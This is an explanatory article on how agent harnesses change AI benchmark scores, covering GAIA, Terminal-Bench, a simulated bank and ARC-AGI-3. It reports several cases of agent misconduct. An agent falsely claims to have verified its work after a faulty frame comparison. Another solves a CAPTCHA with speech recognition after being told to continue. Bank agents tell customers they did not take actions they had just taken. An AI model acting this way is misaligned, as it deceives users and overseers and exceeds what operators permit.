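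A software bug can also distort the measured gap between harnesses. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three harnesses on the two easier levels of the GAIA questions. One harness was a simple ReAct loop, one planned everything before acting, and one divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. A bug in the connection to the model's provider ruined many of Claude Opus 4.7's runs, mostly in the two structured harnesses. When those runs were counted as failures, the gap between the model's best and worst harness was 14 points on level 2 and 13 points on level 1. Excluding them widened the level 2 gap to 28 points and narrowed the level 1 gap to 3. The 28-point gap doesn't measure the effect of planning alone, because the simple loop also had a different web tool.

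### Four harnesses, four models

Larger crossed experiments can show how often such gaps occur. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) crossed four general-purpose harnesses (OpenCode, Codex, Pi and DeepAgents) with four models. Every agent had the same tasks, permissions and limits, and attempted each task four times. The researchers collected 52,168 runs, including those from two reference systems and some extra tests.

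The table shows how many percentage points separated each model's best and worst harness on the four benchmarks that all the models could attempt. Each score is an average over four runs.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Flash | MiniMax M3 | Kimi K2.7 | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench-45 (long code repairs) | 5 | 32 | 38 | 12 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 8 | 18 | 13 | 3 |
| VitaBench (customer services) | 11 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
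| LOCA-Bench (long plans with many tools) | 30 | 74 | 46 | 28 |

The gaps were fairly small on VitaBench, where the researchers switched off the harnesses' own tools, so agents could act only through the simulated businesses' functions. The largest gap was on LOCA-Bench, where MiniMax M3 solved 87% of the tasks in Codex and 13% in Pi. In Codex it even beat GPT-5.5, which solved 76% there.

No harness was best in every case. Kimi did better in OpenCode than in Codex on code repairs (49% versus 11%), but worse on LOCA-Bench (28% versus 54%). Changing the harness could also change which of two models scored higher. On the code repairs, DeepSeek beat MiniMax by 36% to 31% in Codex, but MiniMax won by 63% to 32% in OpenCode.

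OpenCode was still the best choice overall. The researchers compared each harness's score with the same model's best score on that benchmark, counting only runs that ended properly. For the three models that could attempt all six benchmarks, OpenCode averaged 87% of the best score, Pi 77%, Codex 74% and DeepAgents 64%. OpenCode stayed first whichever model or benchmark they left out, but the order of the others changed. This gives developers who need one harness for several models some reason to choose OpenCode, though it may score much lower than another harness on a particular task.

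In *PolyWorkBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found equally uneven effects on 67 workplace tasks that mix several languages. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, a gap of 22.5 points, while GLM-5.1 scored between 78.1% and 79.0% in all four harnesses. But each score is the best of three runs, so the results don't show how large the gaps would be on average. The benchmark labels these scores "Pass@1," a term that usually means the average success of a single attempt.

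### Finished runs that solved nothing

*When Agents Fail* also separates solving a task from finishing a run validly. A run is valid if it ends normally and leaves a result the grader can read, even if the result is wrong. Kimi K2.7's runs on ClawMark, a set of office tasks spanning several simulated days, show how much the two can differ.

| Harness | Runs that finished validly | Average score (out of 100) |
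|---|---|---|
| Codex | 100% | 12.0 |
| Pi | 99% | 11.9 |
| OpenCode | 88% | 70.4 |
| DeepAgents | 53% | 58.7 |

A developer who monitored only crashes and missing files would rank the two worst harnesses first. DeepAgents, by contrast, often hit a time limit or ended abnormally after doing useful work. ClawMark gives credit for the changes an agent made before its run ended, and nearly a third of DeepAgents' score came from such runs.

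The researchers looked for the cause of the low scores. In some runs, Kimi's reasoning described an action to take next, but the output contained neither the action nor any text for the user. This happened in 40.5% of the runs in Pi, 6.75% of those in Codex and none in the other two harnesses. The affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the unaffected ones in the same harness, so something else must have kept nearly all of the runs in Pi and Codex from succeeding.

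MiniMax M3 had the opposite problem in Codex on AgentSkillOS, where the tasks are to produce finished documents and other files. Runs that ended validly averaged about 95 out of 100, but only just over a third did, so the overall score was 36. A harness developer could raise this score a lot by fixing how runs end, but the same fix would not help Kimi on ClawMark.

A valid ending doesn't protect against false confidence either. Li, Zhou and colleagues reviewed all 45 tasks that Kimi K3 failed in openJiuwen on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks. The agent wrote a closing report in 35 of them, and each time it claimed to have verified all the requirements. One task was to design a game console chip whose video output had to match a reference exactly. The agent greatly reduced the mismatch with real repairs, then got it to zero by comparing frame 40 of one video with frame 60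 of another. When the harness prompted it to check its work again, it repeated the faulty comparison. The grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440.

### Persistence, reviewers and bank rules

A harness can also change which actions an agent will take. In another of Li, Zhou and colleagues' tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran into a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs out. In three harnesses, it stopped and asked the user to complete the test. Two of the runs ended there with a score of zero. The third harness, openJiuwen, automatically sent messages telling the model to continue. After the second message, the model installed speech recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the test and passed it. That run got full marks, although many operators would forbid an agent from completing a CAPTCHA this way.

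*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested this kind of effect systematically at a simulated bank with 11 groups of rules based on EU law. Four open-weight models handled 156 customer requests in five harnesses. Ordinary code checked the log of executed actions for anything forbidden and for permitted requests the agent had wrongly refused.

In the basic harness, a tool loop with the bank's full manual in the prompt, the agent broke a rule in 9.6% of cases. In another version, a second call to the same model reviewed each message and each action that would change an account before it took effect. Violations fell to 6.4% and wrongful refusals didn't rise, though the agent read about 1.8 times as many tokens. Since the agent and its reviewer were the same model, they shared some errors. Customers may withdraw from a credit agreement within 14 days, and the agents often miscounted the days,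 which a line of ordinary code could have counted. The agents got 66.7% of the withdrawal cases right with or without the reviewer.

In a third version, the agent could read the manual only by searching it. Agents broke a rule in 10.3% of cases when a search found a relevant section and in 17.1% when none did. The effect of switching from the full manual to search differed by model. Qwen3.8-flash-next fell from 89.7% of cases handled correctly to 82.1%, while DeepSeek V4 Flash improved from 84.6% to 89.7%. Another model performed almost the same in every harness. The test for whether harness effects differ between models gave *p* = 0.07, so this pattern is suggestive, and a larger experiment might not confirm it.

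Two model judges, with a human check, also compared the agents' messages with their actions. In 26% of violations, the agent told the customer it had not taken an action that it had just taken. Anyone who reviewed only the conversation would have recorded these violations as correct refusals.

### What the ARC-AGI-3 adapter added

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by ARC Prize, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and scores agents on how many actions they need compared with people. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in an adapted harness and 70.3% in the standard one, according to an ARC Prize announcement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The run in the adapted harness cost about $4,100, compared with $24,200 in the standard one. ARC Prize lists only the 100% in its table of *Results* and doesn't name the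 harness.

The adapted harness contains no knowledge of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers an earlier model, explains how the two harnesses differ. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the visible notes it chooses to keep. The adapted harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction to shorten the history when it grows too long.

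OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that without these features, the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. With both features switched on, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much.

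The loss of reasoning matters more when the model has little time to reconstruct it. At its lowest setting for reasoning effort above none, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% in the standard harness and 98.0% with the adapter. At the highest setting, it scored 62.7% and 98.6%. As with agents that learn from experience, a short note was a poor substitute for the full record. But the fuller memory makes oversight harder, because ARC Prize can read the model's notes but not the private reasoning that the adapter preserves.

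Whether the 100% counts as the model's own achievement depends partly on the definition. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, as long as the tester reports them and the cost. By that standard, the adapter is fair. The standard harness is still useful for measuring how well a model performs with only its own notes.

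### Models that have practiced with one harness

OpenAI adds that it trains its models with their reasoning retained and with compaction, as in its own products. The standard ARC harness therefore removed something the model had learned to rely on. This complicates every comparison of one model in two harnesses, because the model may already have had months of training in one of them. The CORE-Bench team suspected that the Claude 4.5 models had been trained in Claude Code in this way.

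Li, Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment in which a system called Polar trained a model inside an unmodified harness by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful runs. The same model gained 22.6 points from training in Codex but only 0.6 points in Qwen Code, its own maker's harness, probably because it had little left to learn about Qwen Code. If so, a harness can look bad partly because the model is unfamiliar with it, and training can fix that. Li, Zhou and colleagues also cite Kyungmin Kim and colleagues, who found that agents trained in a minimal harness did much worse when their tools changed.

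Li, Zhou and colleagues' own results show that a model often doesn't do best in its maker's harness, so practice can't be the only factor. The table gives the share of 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks that each pairing of model and harness solved.

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen | Claude Code or Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57% | 35% | 30% | 41% | 49% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 52% | 60% | 54% | 56% |
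| GLM-5.3 | 41% | 43% | 32% | 41% | n/a |
| Kimi K3 | 11% | 17% | 11% | 29% | n/a |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3% | 10% | 6% | 8% | n/a |

On this benchmark, Claude solved more tasks in OpenHands than in Claude Code, though Claude Code was its best harness on the other two benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra did not do best in Codex on any of the three. DeepSeek V4 Pro did best in DeepSeek Harness on this benchmark but had its lowest scores there on the other two. METR's results are similar, but METR tested the general GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, a version specialized for coding that might be much better at using Codex. METR doubts that using GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon.

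A developer can use a fixed-model comparison to choose a harness for that particular model. The comparison is weaker evidence about which harness is better designed, because the result might reverse with a model trained differently.

### Do better models absorb the harness?

Many developers expect harnesses to matter less as models improve, and there is evidence for this. Anthropic could drop some parts of its coding harness when a new model no longer needed them. METR's simple loop did as well as Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra got its highest Terminal-Bench score in Pi, a harness with only four tools, at $4.66 per task. In DeepSeek Harness, which has 26 tools, it scored 8 points lower at $19.94 per task. Newer models also do better in a poor harness. In the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% in July 2026 to 70.3% in November.

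Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that the harness will still matter as models improve. They describe an agent as a feedback loop in which the model receives only the information the harness passes to it. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it can't respond to an error message it never receives, as happened in Kimi's GIMP run. They also argue that, on long tasks and among models of similar ability, the harness often affects the score more than the choice of model does. On SWE-bench Pro, for instance, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one harness, while switching harnesses changed Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points.

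That comparison depends heavily on which models and harnesses are included. Choosing models of similar ability keeps the differences between models small, and including one bad harness makes the differences between harnesses large. The Terminal-Bench results support the claim for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, but not for all five models. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 10% of the tasks in its best harness, well below the 30% that Claude solved in its worst.

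The narrower claim, that the gap persists in strong models, has better support. Before collecting any data, Starace predicted that the strongest models would be the least sensitive to the harness. But on the level 2 GAIA questions, excluding the ruined runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was the most sensitive of the three Claude models, with a gap of 28 points compared with 22 for the weaker Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.5's gap was only 6 points, so capability alone doesn't predict sensitivity. On CORE-Bench, the newest model had the largest gap. Claude Opus 5's scores on Terminal-Bench 4 varied by 27 points, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 30 points lower on ARC-AGI-3 without its past reasoning.

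The two sides are partly talking about different parts of a harness. Detailed instructions, imposed plans and small steps make up for weaknesses in a model's judgment, so a better model may not need them and may even do worse with them. Memory and feedback supply information the model can't otherwise have. The evidence that models are outgrowing harnesses comes mostly from studies of instructions, plans and small steps, while the ARC-AGI-3 and GIMP cases involve memory and feedback. No experiment has yet removed the two kinds of parts separately across several generations of models, which is what it would take to settle the disagreement.

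### One good run or four

Most of these comparisons measure average success, which is a poor guide to consistency. Li, Zhou and colleagues counted one run per task, so a difference of a few points between two harnesses may be luck. With GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4, for example, Codex and Pi differ by only three tasks. Huyut also ran each case once per model and harness, with output randomness switched off, but the cases came in two wordings and with two levels of customer pressure. Starace made three attempts at each question to estimate how uncertain the averages were. The CORE-Bench, METR and ARC-AGI-3 results are single scores or time horizons.

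Of the eight comparisons, only *When Agents Fail* reports average success next to the share of tasks that an agent solved at least once. In OpenCode, MiniMax M3 solved 37 of the 45 long code repairs at least once in four attempts, and succeeded in 113 of its 180 attempts. From those totals, the number of repairs it completed all four times could be as low as 2, if it solved most of the 37 three times out of four, or as high as 25, if its failures were concentrated on fewer tasks. An operator would want to know the actual number, but none of the eight comparisons includes the share of tasks completed every time among its main results.

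*PolyWorkBench* hints that the harness affects consistency as well as average success. For each pairing, it gives the score of the best complete run and a second score that counts the best of three attempts at each task. If an agent succeeds and fails on the same tasks in every run, the two scores will be almost equal. For Claude Opus 4.8, they differed by 0.4 points in Claude Code and 8.8 in Codex, and for seven of the eight models the difference was smaller in Claude Code. This is weak evidence, because a score above 90% has little room to rise. GPT-5.5's two scores in Claude Code were also identical, at 81.5%, which would be strange for three independent runs on 67 tasks.
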